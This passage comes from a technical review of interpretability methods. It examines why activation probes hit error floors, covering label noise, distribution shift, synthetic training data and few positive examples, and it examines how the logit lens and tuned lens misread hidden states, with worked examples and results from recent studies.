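Much of the remaining floor on the truth task probably comes from facts the model doesn't know. The test statements cover obscure subjects, such as the original language of *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar*, and a small model may never have learned the answer. The error also fell during pretraining. For the 7B version of OLMo-3, the last-token probe's error with a million labels was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.111 in the released model. Training the same model to be an assistant lowered the error further, to 0.096. This later training presumably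 teaches few such facts, so part of the base model's floor may have come from knowledge that the model had but that was hard for the probe to read.

Wrong labels raise the floor in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose that a random share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels in each class is wrong, and that $E$ is the probe's error on correct labels. Take one example labelled positive and one labelled negative. Both labels are right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, and the probe then misorders the pair with probability $E$. Both are wrong with probability $\varepsilon^2$, which reverses the result. Otherwise the two examples really belong to the same class, and their order is a coin toss. The measured error is therefore

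$$(1-\varepsilon)^2E+\varepsilon^2(1-E)+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)E.$$

If 5% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect probe has a measured error of 0.05.

Random mistakes in the training labels do less lasting damage. If each label of a balanced yes-or-no property is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, the average label at every hidden state is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. This leaves the best least-squares direction and the ranking of the texts unchanged. The probe needs more examples to find that direction, but the floor of its learning curve doesn't rise.

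Systematic labeling mistakes are worse than random ones. If annotators mark every mention of medicine as high-stakes, the probe learns that rule, and more labels only make it learn the rule more precisely. The learning curve will still look excellent if the test labels contain the same mistake.

Wu and Wei suspect label errors in their policy-violation task, whose labels come from a mix of human votes, category lists and judgements by language models. Their size law fits this task worst, with an average error of 0.016 compared with 0.005 to 0.010 on the others. The task's floor also falls most slowly with model size in the Qwen2.5 family. A constant share of wrong test labels would slow the decline, but the floor would also fall slowly if larger models found the task only slightly easier.

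### Training data unlike the test data

The way Wu and Wei split the data may also contribute to the floor on the truth task. They held out whole types of fact, such as who married whom, for testing, so training on more statements about birthplaces may not teach a probe to recognise false statements about marriages.

Other studies measure this kind of error more directly. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Linear probes did well when training and test data came from the same distribution, but much worse when the distributions differed, especially for long answers. The information was still in the hidden states, but its relationship to correctness had changed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

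The size of a distribution shift is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a classifier loses. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) describes classifiers tested on artificial data whose distribution was known exactly, so the distance between the old and new distributions could be calculated. That distance explained only 4% of the variation in lost accuracy, and the kind of shift mattered far more.

#### Synthetic conversations

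Teams that monitor rare behaviour often have a language model write the training examples. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained linear probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. The training sets contained 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, and each of the 14 test sets had a different kind of conversation.

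To find the cause of the floor, Checkervarty trained and tested one group of probes on synthetic conversations and another on real ones. The table gives the median AUROC that the fitted curves approach.

| Concept | Synthetic conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Harmful replies | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Both groups used the same model, layer and type of linear probe. Real conversations brought the AUROC to almost 1, so neither nonlinearity nor missing information can explain the lower level with synthetic ones. The synthetic conversations weren't similar enough to the real ones, and the gap closed when they were improved rather than when more were added. When a language model wrote the generation prompts after seeing samples from a test set, the fitted level rose by as much as 0.23, while the number of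 examples needed to get halfway to it hardly changed.

Differences between kinds of conversation can also make a curve fall slowly. With synthetic conversations of the right kind for the test set, probes made half of their eventual gain after a median of 11 examples for instruction following and 7 each for harmful replies and high-stakes situations. With a mixture of all kinds, they needed 117 for instruction following, 18 for harmful replies and 8 for high-stakes situations. Probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others had a median AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations and 0.80 for instruction following. Most of the examples in a mixed instruction set therefore did little to improve the probe on any particular test set.

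Checkervarty turns this into a rough rule for budgeting. If a concept covers $K$ kinds of conversation and $T$ is the AUROC when a probe trained on one kind judges the others, a mixed set needs about

$$1+2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a set of the right kind. For instruction following, with six kinds and $T=0.80$, the rule gives 3, while the measured multiplier was between 5 and 6. With real conversations, the rule was within a factor of two on 12 of 14 test sets.

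More synthetic data can make a probe worse. In one case, where the generator received only a definition of instruction following and an example, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.778 with 80 conversations to 0.712 with 590. As the sample grows, the probe approaches the best map for the synthetic text, which may be a poor map for real text. Estimation error on the training distribution can therefore shrink while error on the test distribution rises.

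#### A handful of positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied cases where a team has thousands of ordinary texts but only a few examples of the behaviour it wants to catch. They trained spam probes on Gemma-2-9B and dishonesty probes on Llama-3.3-70B. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the available negatives instead of only as many negatives as positives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.007.

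The variance of a difference of means explains this pattern. It is proportional to

$$\frac1{n_+}+\frac1{n_-},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 5 of each, the sum is 0.40. Raising the negatives to 1,750 cuts it to 0.20, and no further supply of negatives can reduce it below that, because the five positives still contribute a fifth. With 100 of each, the sum is already down to 0.02, so there is much less to gain.

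Tyagi and Heimersheim then had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives with these emails raised the AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing it 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse on average, particularly when there were very few real emails.

At twice the original number of positive examples, half are synthetic. At 20 times, 95% are, so the average positive example mainly reflects the generator's style. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes overfitted to that style, and they found that some of the generated emails were very similar to each other. Performance fell most for probes that compare a text with the average example of each class, while the benefit for linear probes tapered off. Probes on sparse autoencoder features kept improving even at 20 times. All the hidden states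 came from the same model and layer, so nonlinearity in the model cannot explain the decline.

### When a null result means too little data

A probe that fails to find something may have had too few examples. One safeguard is a positive control, a similar task on which a working probe should succeed. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used one in a study of whether a model represents the path it decides not to take. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B descriptions of small artificial worlds, each with two possible first moves, and had it choose one. Sion then tested whether a probe could predict, from the hidden state just before the answer, which of two continuations on the unchosen path led to a reward.

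The probe was right 47.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As a positive control, it also had to identify the first state on the chosen path from 12 candidates. It did so in 39.9% of cases, below the 80% that Sion had set in advance, so the 47.9% result was inconclusive.

Sion then looked at a better layer and varied the size of the training set. The score on the control rose steadily:

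| Training worlds | Accuracy on the control |
|---|---|
| About 218 | 39.4% |
| About 421 | 62.1% |
| About 852 | 75.2% |
| After a further extension of the dataset | 88.6% |

The curve shows that with 218 worlds, the probe mostly lacked data. A researcher who stopped there could easily have concluded that the model doesn't encode the first state on its chosen path in a form the probe can read. After the extension, the probe also identified the rewarded continuation on the chosen path 75.6% of the time.

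The result for the unchosen path remained close to chance, at 52.1% ($p=0.18$). This second null result is more informative than the first because the same probe had passed its controls. It still doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the 95% interval (48.0% to 55.7%) is consistent with a weak signal, and the model may encode the unchosen path in a form that this probe cannot read.

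An earlier probe in the same project failed because of its design. It represented each candidate by the model's context-free input embeddings and couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt named. Representing the candidates by hidden states from the prompt raised accuracy on the first chosen state from near chance to about 96%. A low score on a positive control therefore shows that something is wrong with the measurement, but only a learning curve can show whether more data would fix it.

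### Why short curves give unreliable floors

It is tempting to fit a formula to a few hundred labels and read off the floor. The trouble is that very different floors can produce almost the same early curve. Take the form that Wu and Wei use, with floor $F$ and halfway point $D_0$:

$$E(D)=F+(0.5-F)\,\frac{D_0}{D+D_0}\;\approx\;0.5-\frac{0.5-F}{D_0}\,D\quad\text{when } D\ll D_0.$$

Early in the curve, the data determine only the ratio $(0.5-F)/D_0$. A low floor $F$ with a late halfway point $D_0$ can give the same ratio as a high floor with an early one.

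| Labels | $F=0.05$, $D_0=4{,}500$ | $F=0.20$, $D_0=3{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 300 | 0.472 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.425 |
| 10,000 | 0.190 | 0.269 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.052 | 0.201 |

The two curves differ by only 0.007 at 1,000 labels, although one floor is four times the other. Variation between training samples could easily hide that difference.

Checkervarty found the same problem in real curves. Of the 424 curves that showed a clear gain, a third had a 95% interval for the halfway point that spanned more than a factor of ten. Among curves still climbing at the largest sample, about half had an interval that wide.

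A flat stretch in a learning curve doesn't prove that the curve has reached its floor either. One of Checkervarty's instruction-following probes had an AUROC of 0.602 with 80 synthetic conversations, 0.616 with 110 and 0.619 with 170, but the AUROC then rose to 0.680 with 350 and 0.710 with 590.

These mistakes can lead to the wrong choice between more labels and a larger model. Wu and Wei's laws, which also use the curves of smaller models, led to the cheaper option in 33 of 45 cases. Fitting a power law with a floor to the current model's own curve did so in only 18, and switching to the larger model once the curve had flattened did so in 26.

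## The logit lens

The logit lens requires no training. It applies a fixed rule to a hidden state, so more data can't improve it, and all of its error on a given prompt is systematic.

### Setting the later updates to zero

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream. The final hidden state $h_L$ is therefore the state at layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add:

$$h_L=h_\ell+\sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1}F_k(h_k).$$

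The model's output is $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L))$. The logit lens sets the sum to zero and leaves the other steps alone:

$$q_\ell=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens sets $M_\ell$ to the identity matrix and the offset to zero in the general formula for lenses. The same hidden state always gives the same reading, so for a fixed input the lens has no estimation variance. An average over 500 prompts still has sampling noise from the choice of prompts.

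At the last layer, there are no later updates for the lens to leave out, so it must reproduce the model's output exactly. Checking this is a simple test of any implementation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports an exact match on every prompt, and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a match on more than 99% of output tokens.

The reason the lens should work at earlier layers is less obvious. As *interpreting GPT* points out, a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 does but rotate its vectors at every layer. The rotations would lose no information, but the lens would return nonsense. Two features of transformers discourage such rotations, though neither guarantees that the coordinates stay the same. A layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, so keeping the same coordinates is the default. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours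 many small changes over a few big ones.

### Where the error comes from

Suppose that the target is the model's final output. Let $\bar u$ be the average of the total later update over many texts, $\bar h_\ell$ the average hidden state, and $A$ the best linear map from $h_\ell$ to $h_L$ once both have their averages subtracted. What the lens leaves out is then

$$h_L-h_\ell=\underbrace{\bar u}_{\text{average update}}+\underbrace{(A-I)(h_\ell-\bar h_\ell)}_{\text{change of coordinates}}+\underbrace{e}_{\text{remaining computation}}$$

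The remainder $e$ averages to zero and is uncorrelated with $h_\ell$, so the mean squared sizes of the average update, the change of coordinates, and $e$ add up to the mean squared distance between $h_\ell$ and $h_L$. A fixed linear correction could remove the first two, but not $e$.

As a small example, suppose there is no normalisation, the first coordinate of a hidden state is the score for "yes", and the second is the score for "no". The logit lens decodes a hidden state of (2, 1) as "yes". If the later layers add (0, 3) to every state, the model ends at (2, 4) and outputs "no". If they instead swap the two coordinates, it ends at (1, 2) and also outputs "no". If attention adds (0, 2) on this prompt only, the model ends at (2, 3) and outputs "no" for a reason that could not be found in the original state.

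Belrose and colleagues note that replacing the later layers' updates with zero is somewhat arbitrary. If those updates are far from zero on average, the model can use their average as a constant term, which the lens omits on every prompt.

**Change of coordinates.** Belrose and colleagues also compared the covariance matrices of the hidden states at different layers of Pythia 12B. Two coordinates with extreme variance, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison. Without them, the matrices became smoothly less similar as the distance between layers grew. This is indirect evidence of a change of coordinates, because a layer can change the covariance without moving the directions that represent tokens. The matrix $A$ is also inconclusive, because it combines a change of coordinates with any real computation that is linear.

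*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) studied models that process sound and images as well as text. In three of them, including MiniCPM-o 2.6, the logit lens showed almost no signal for the correct answer at any layer on misleading inputs, while trained linear probes decoded the misleading signal with 83–99% accuracy.

**Remaining computation.** The clearest example in *interpreting GPT* is a prompt that contains "when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and then repeats "when people say". GPT-2 correctly continues with "plasma", but the word ranks low in the lens until the very last layers. The model apparently keeps the word at an earlier position and retrieves it only at the end.

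Late layers can also reverse a preference. *Semantic Gravity Wells* examined a 28-layer model instructed to avoid a certain word. The word's lens probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell in runs where the model complied, but kept rising in runs where it did not. A reading at layer 25 therefore overstates the chance of the word in the runs where the model complied. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) describes the same kind of reversal, in which the final layers overwrite a wrong intermediate preference.

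**Normalisation.** Most current models divide the hidden state by its root-mean-square size before the unembedding. If the example has a third coordinate with zero weight in both tokens' scores, the state (2, 1, 0) gives "yes" a probability of 68%, but (2, 1, 20) gives it only 52%, because the large coordinate shrinks the other two. If later layers remove that coordinate, the lens has understated the model's confidence. This division can't change the ranking of tokens for a given vector, so the top token is safer to interpret than its probability.

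### Marginal bias

Belrose and colleagues measured the systematic error by comparing averages. Let $p(v)$ be the probability that the model gives token $v$, averaged over all positions in a large body of text, and let $q_\ell(v)$ be the same average for the lens at layer $\ell$. The marginal bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)=\sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}.$$

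Take a vocabulary of three tokens and two equally common prompts.

| | "the" | "cat" | "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model, prompt 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Model, average | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lens, prompt 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Lens, prompt 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Lens, average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The marginal bias is $0.5\log_2 2+0.25\log_2 1+0.25\log_2\tfrac12=0.25$ bits.

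A researcher who applied this lens to the remaining layers would see the average probability of "the" rise from 0.25 to 0.50 and might conclude that the model was gathering evidence for it. Belrose and colleagues object that a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction. Anyone who knew this lens's bias could profit by betting on "the" at the lens's odds.

A lens can have zero marginal bias and still be inaccurate. A lens that swapped the model's answers for prompts 1 and 2 would match the model's averages exactly, but each reading would be off by 1.2 bits. The marginal bias is never larger than the average divergence on single prompts, which is 0.32 bits for the lens in the table.

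In 2023, Belrose and colleagues found a marginal bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even though they kept the model's last layer in place. With a bias that large, the average probability the lens gives a typical token from the model's output is about 1/16 to 1/32 of the average the model gives it. For comparison, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits. The evaluation sample had 16.4 million tokens, so sampling noise can't account for the lens's bias.

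The logit lens was already known to work poorly on GPT-Neo, and it also failed on BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of those last two models, its top token was often the input token. In GPT-2, though, intermediate readings almost never looked like the input. Because the lens can give different results in different models, we can't tell from the 2023 figures how large the bias is in current ones.

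### Function vectors

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built one for naming capital cities by taking the difference between a model's average hidden state on prompts with worked examples and its average on prompts without them. Adding this vector to the hidden state of a new prompt without examples often makes the model name the capital.

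Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models and counted a method as successful if it scored above 10%. Steering succeeded where the logit lens failed in 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, and the reverse happened in three. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time with the best of eight prompt wordings (66.5% on average), but the capital's first token was among the lens's top ten on at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer.

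Those two figures come from different runs. Nadaf read the lens without the function vector, and in that condition the model named the capital only 8% of the time. The best lens reading also came from the last layer, where the reading is the model's output. So the lens correctly showed that the unsteered model wasn't about to name the capital.

Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the lens score for the colours of objects from 1% to 92%. On the base Llama model, the score for capitals never exceeded 7.8%, and Nadaf suggests that steering there works through channels that the lens can't detect. That explanation can't hold at the last layer, where a model about to say "Paris" must give "Paris" the top score. The low score more likely comes from how the two tests were scored. Steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in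 up to five generated tokens, while the lens had to show the answer's first token immediately. A reply that began "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test but could fail the lens test.

The study does show a fault in using the lens to judge steering vectors. Nadaf applied the lens directly to the function vectors and got unrelated word fragments, even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. The capitals vector worked best when added at layer 4 of 32. The lens sets the later updates to zero, so it ignores the 28 layers that turn the instruction into an answer.

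Some evidence also suggests that models hold information the output layer doesn't read. A small MLP probe, with a control task to catch memorisation, recovered the answer in five of the ten disputed cases. The clearest case was the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The correct letter was in the probe's top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the lens. The model may have been storing the letter for a later token, such as one after a quotation mark.

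Three of the other five cases concerned object colours. There are only about eight colours, so any probe that has learned the list does well on a top-ten measure, and the control scored higher than the real probe. That result can't show whether the information was present. Nadaf also tried to rule out a change of coordinates by fitting a scale and an offset to each coordinate, which closed one of the 14 gaps tested. This correction can't undo a rotation, so coordinate drift remains a possible explanation.

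### Counting

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) gave the 36-layer Qwen3-8B short passages and asked, for example, how many cats were in them. Linear probes on hidden states averaged over the mentions of the animal predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.997, which is a typical error of about 0.2 for the counts in the dataset. On the same averaged states, the logit lens ranked the right number first among 1 to 20 on at most 23.4% of 500 prompts.

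That comparison puts the lens at a slight disadvantage, because no position in the model holds the averaged state. At the last token, which the output layer does read, lens accuracy peaked at 41.6% at layer 26, compared with 38.6% for the model's final output. With 500 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the lens did about as well as the model.

This result reflects count information in the hidden state that the output layer doesn't use, rather than an error in the lens's estimate of the output. Garcia measured the cosine between the probes' count directions and the unembedding rows for number tokens. Its absolute value averaged 0.016 and never exceeded 0.032 at any layer, compared with 0.013 for random directions and 0.115 for the next token, a feature the model does express. Moving the hidden state along the count direction therefore barely changes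 the scores for number tokens.

Garcia then retrained only the nine unembedding rows for the digits 1 to 9, leaving the hidden states unchanged. Accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7% in a test that allowed only digits as answers, but was 0% in free generation. The retrained rows amount to a new linear probe on the final state, so the gain shows that the count can be decoded from that state, but not that the model uses it.

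A probe at layer 0 had already reached an $R^2$ of 0.977. The model can have done little counting by then, so part of the signal may come from surface features of the generated passages. Still, the logit lens predicted the next output well but recovered the count poorly as an intermediate concept, and it would have been wrong to conclude from its low score that the hidden states contain no count.

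### The case for an untrained lens

The logit lens has no trainable parameters, so it can't fit random labels or learn the answer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives this as the main argument for using it. Researchers can still draw wrong conclusions if they pick the best of many layers on the test prompts, or if they assume the model uses whatever information the lens can decode.

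Billa applied the lens to the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B on five kinds of task, such as completing "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". Accuracy was zero from layer 0 to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. On geography prompts, the best lens accuracy was 28%, while an MLP placed before the unembedding reached 100%. Gemma's own accuracy on these prompts was only 60%, so the MLP probably learned some of the answers in training. The lens should match the model's 60% at the last layer, so Billa may have stopped reading before the final state or used a different scoring rule.

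The lens was nevertheless useful for predicting where steering would work. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the highest lens accuracy at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in each of five models. Steering Gemma at its middle layer, a common default, had no effect on factual answers. Depth explains part of the layer-by-layer link between lens accuracy and steering, since both rise towards the output. In the five original tasks, the correlation across layers fell from 0.78 to 0.51 when Billa controlled for depth and used a different correlation measure.

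Billa's and Nadaf's findings may seem contradictory because the two studies used different kinds of vectors. Billa steered towards a particular answer, such as "Paris", so it mattered whether the vector pointed along that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Nadaf's vectors specified a task, and the model had to compute the answer.

When the lens shows an answer, other evidence tends to support it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared the lens with Patchscopes on 8,864 reasoning steps. At middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps, and on the rest Patchscopes found a match that the lens missed. Patchscopes runs the model a second time, and that run may have produced some of the extra matches. The comparison still suggests that a lens reading is much weaker evidence when it shows no answer than when it shows one.

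The lens is safest to use in late layers, because fewer updates are missing there. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) restricts its analysis to the last ten layers for this reason. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top-ranked tokens in early layers are mostly from outside the 1,000 most frequent. This is probably because nearly all tokens are outside the top 1,000. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a token picked at random would be outside it 98% of the time.

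A related method also works well near the output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) scored attention heads, which copy information between positions, by projecting each head's output onto the answer's row of the unembedding. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B cut its score on a retrieval test from 0.401 to zero, while disabling 50 chosen by the best earlier method reduced it to 0.292. Most of the high-scoring heads were in late layers, and the method may favour those layers because its assumption of a direct path to the output is more accurate there.

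### Why more prompts don't help

Let $q_i$ be the lens's probability for some token on prompt $i$, and $p_i$ the model's. Averaged over $N$ independent prompts, the error is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(q_i-p_i)=E[q-p]+\text{sampling noise},$$

where the noise shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ and $E[q-p]$ doesn't depend on $N$.

In the three-token example, the lens gives "the" a probability of 0.4 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, for an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.22 to 0.28 with 100 prompts, and from 0.247 to 0.253 with 10,000. The model's true average is 0.50, so adding prompts narrows the interval around the wrong value.

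Comparing two groups of prompts at the same layer is somewhat safer, because the constant part of the error largely cancels in the difference between their logits, though not exactly, because of the normalisation. Errors from changes of coordinates and from computation that differs between the groups don't cancel.

A researcher can measure the bias accurately by averaging if they also record the model's real outputs. But removing the bias requires fitting at least a constant for each layer, and a fitted constant has its own estimation error.

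## The tuned lens

The simplest correction to the logit lens adds a fitted offset to every hidden state before decoding it, in place of the missing average update. Belrose and colleagues start from that version and add a fitted matrix, which can also undo a change of coordinates. The result is the tuned lens:

$$q_\ell=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big).$$

Training changes only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$.

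### Fitting the maps

To train the lens for one layer, researchers run text through the model and store the hidden state $h_\ell$ and the model's final distribution $p$ at every token position. Gradient descent then adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)$. The training never uses the actual next token, so extracting information that the model hasn't learned to use doesn't lower the loss.

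For a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each layer's map has $4{,}096^2+4{,}096$ weights, or about 16.8 million, which comes to about 537 million for 32 layers. With a vocabulary of 50,000, fitting a new unembedding for each layer would take around 205 million weights per layer. Belrose and colleagues found that this alternative needed much more training and often ended with worse predictions.

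Each lens was trained for 250 steps on $2^{18}$ tokens per step, or 65.5 million tokens in total. That is only about four tokens per weight, which is low compared with the figures for probes, but the relevant ratio is about 16,000 tokens per input, because in a least-squares version of the task each row of the matrix is a separate regression on the same 4,096 inputs. If the tokens were independent, the estimation error would be less than a ten-thousandth of the error that the best map leaves. Tokens from the same passage aren't independent, but even if each of the 32,000 chunks of text counted as only one independent example, the estimation error would be about 15% of the error that the best map leaves.

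Training on whole distributions also reduces variance, because $p$ doesn't have the sampling noise of a single randomly drawn next word. As in the 100-coordinate example, the fitted maps then vary only because of the part of the output that the lens can't reproduce.

Belrose and colleagues also start every matrix at the identity and every offset at zero, so an untrained tuned lens is the logit lens. Gradient descent hardly changes the weights for directions in which the hidden states barely vary, and those are the weights the data determine least well. Weight decay can add to this effect. *LatentLens* (2026) writes the map as $h+Wh+b$ with $W$ starting at zero, so a penalty on $W$ pulls the result towards the logit lens. Like a ridge penalty, this lowers variance but adds some bias.

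The cost in computing time is small. A full set of lenses took under an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

### The results from 2023

Belrose and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Their main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a prediction gives more probability to the true next token (a perplexity of 10 matches the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens). The tuned lens consistently had lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its results varied less between separately trained models. On one passage, the logit lens gave interpretable words only from layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B onward, while the tuned lens gave them at earlier layers.

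The marginal bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B also fell far below the logit lens's 4 to 5 bits. The training procedure nearly guarantees this. If we ignore the normalisation and set the derivative of the loss with respect to the offset to zero, we get

$$W_U^\top\,E[q_\ell-p]=0.$$

With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this is a set of 4,096 equations that the average error must satisfy. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is larger than that, so the equations allow some marginal bias, but not the large, systematic bias of the logit lens. Fitting the offset alone is enough to satisfy the equations, so a low marginal bias is weak evidence that the lens uses any information in the hidden state.

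A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only slightly higher loss. In Pythia 12B, the extra loss was larger for pairs of layers whose hidden states had less similar covariance matrices (the rank correlation between similarity and extra loss was −0.78). These results support the idea that coordinates change gradually with depth.

Lenses also transferred to fine-tuned models. On a set of assistant conversations, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B did as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On general web text, the transferred lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. An English token is around four bytes long, so the gap could exceed one bit per token at the worst layer.

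Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. They searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, removing each direction by fixing the hidden state's component along it at its average value. They then looked for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Finally, they removed each direction from the model's own hidden states and ran the remaining layers.

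At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a strong influence on the lens but little on the model. A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the ten most influential directions with their values from another text. The lens's output and the model's output tended to change in similar ways. The similarity was greater in later layers, and somewhat greater for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Both tests measure effects on the next output, so they don't show whether the lens displays the steps that lead to it.

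### Skipping to the output

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens often doesn't display those steps. On the Mars prompt, it returned "red" from 38% of the way up the model. On the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, it returned the next letter of the sequence, while the Jacobian lens returned a coherent series of related concepts. On a poem and on a face drawn in text characters, the tuned lens returned whitespace, which was the correct next token.

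They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, but they also found it in larger tests of known intermediate concepts. The tuned lens sometimes showed the concepts, but ranked them below predictions of the output. This happened with "Mars" in some layers, and with "big" and "nine" on two other prompts.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that early hidden states indicate what kind of token the answer will be, and that the lens then returns the most likely token of that kind. If so, the lens may assign 38% to "red" because it is a common colour word, and the match with the final answer would not show that the model had already worked out the colour of Mars.

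A tuned lens can miss an intermediate concept because it fits the model's output well. Suppose that a hidden state scores 2 for "Mars" and 0 for "red", and that the later layers always move the "Mars" score to "red". The logit lens returns "Mars", which is the correct intermediate concept but has a large error as an estimate of the next output. The best matrix for the tuned lens makes the same move as the later layers, so the tuned lens returns "red", which matches the output exactly but has a large error as an estimate of the intermediate concept.

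More text wouldn't change this result, and neither would a more flexible map. With unlimited data and no restriction on the map, the reading with the lowest average divergence is

$$q^*_\ell(v)=E\big[p(v)\mid h_\ell\big],$$

the model's expected output given the hidden state. On the spider prompt, this ideal lens would return "8" as soon as the hidden state determined the answer, even if the model had only got as far as "spider". A better fit moves the tuned lens closer to $q^*_\ell$, so it can make the intermediate concept harder to see.

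It isn't always clear which problem caused a poor result. *LatentLens* trained tuned lenses for the image positions in vision-language models. Compared with the logit lens, they improved the score by 1.8 percentage points on one of four models and lowered it on the other three. The training set had only 1.15 million tokens from 2,000 images, about 1/57 of the amount used in 2023, so estimation error may have contributed. The next-token prediction at an image position may also have little to do with what that part of the image shows, in which case more images wouldn't help.

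### What the offset contributes

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the tuned lens and the logit lens gave very different readings in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the directions they assigned to the same token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. When the researchers removed the tuned lens's offset, the divergence between the readings fell almost to zero. The fitted matrix was effectively the identity, so nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in these layers came from the offset, which is the same for every input.

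The three-token model from the discussion of marginal bias shows how a constant offset can help so much. Suppose the logit lens at an early layer gives the same reading on both prompts, with most of the probability on "sat". An offset that adds 2.3 to the logit for "the", adds 1.6 to the logit for "cat" and subtracts 1.3 from the logit for "sat" turns this reading into the model's average distribution.

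| | "the" | "cat" | "sat" | Average divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| Model, prompt 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | |
| Logit lens, both prompts | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.06 bits |
| With the offset, both prompts | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 bits |

The offset removes 86% of the divergence, but nobody could tell from the reading which prompt the model had received. For any lens with a constant reading $q$,

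$$\text{average }D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\text{average }D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q),$$

where $\bar p$ is the model's average distribution. The last term is the marginal bias, which falls from 1.78 bits to zero. The other 0.28 bits measure how much the model's output differs between prompts, and only a lens that uses the hidden state can reduce them.

The matrix may have stayed close to the identity because the early hidden states contain little that an affine map can use to predict the output, or because training stopped too soon to move the matrix away from its starting point. A longer run without weight decay would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a fall in divergence at an early layer doesn't show that the lens has extracted information there. A fairer comparison is with a lens that has only an offset.

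#### Do models guess common words first?

The offset also matters for a claim in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, which applied the tuned lens to four models and concluded that they begin with a statistical guess and refine it later. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens on more than 75% of prompts, compared with 33% for the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early readings changed by the last layer.

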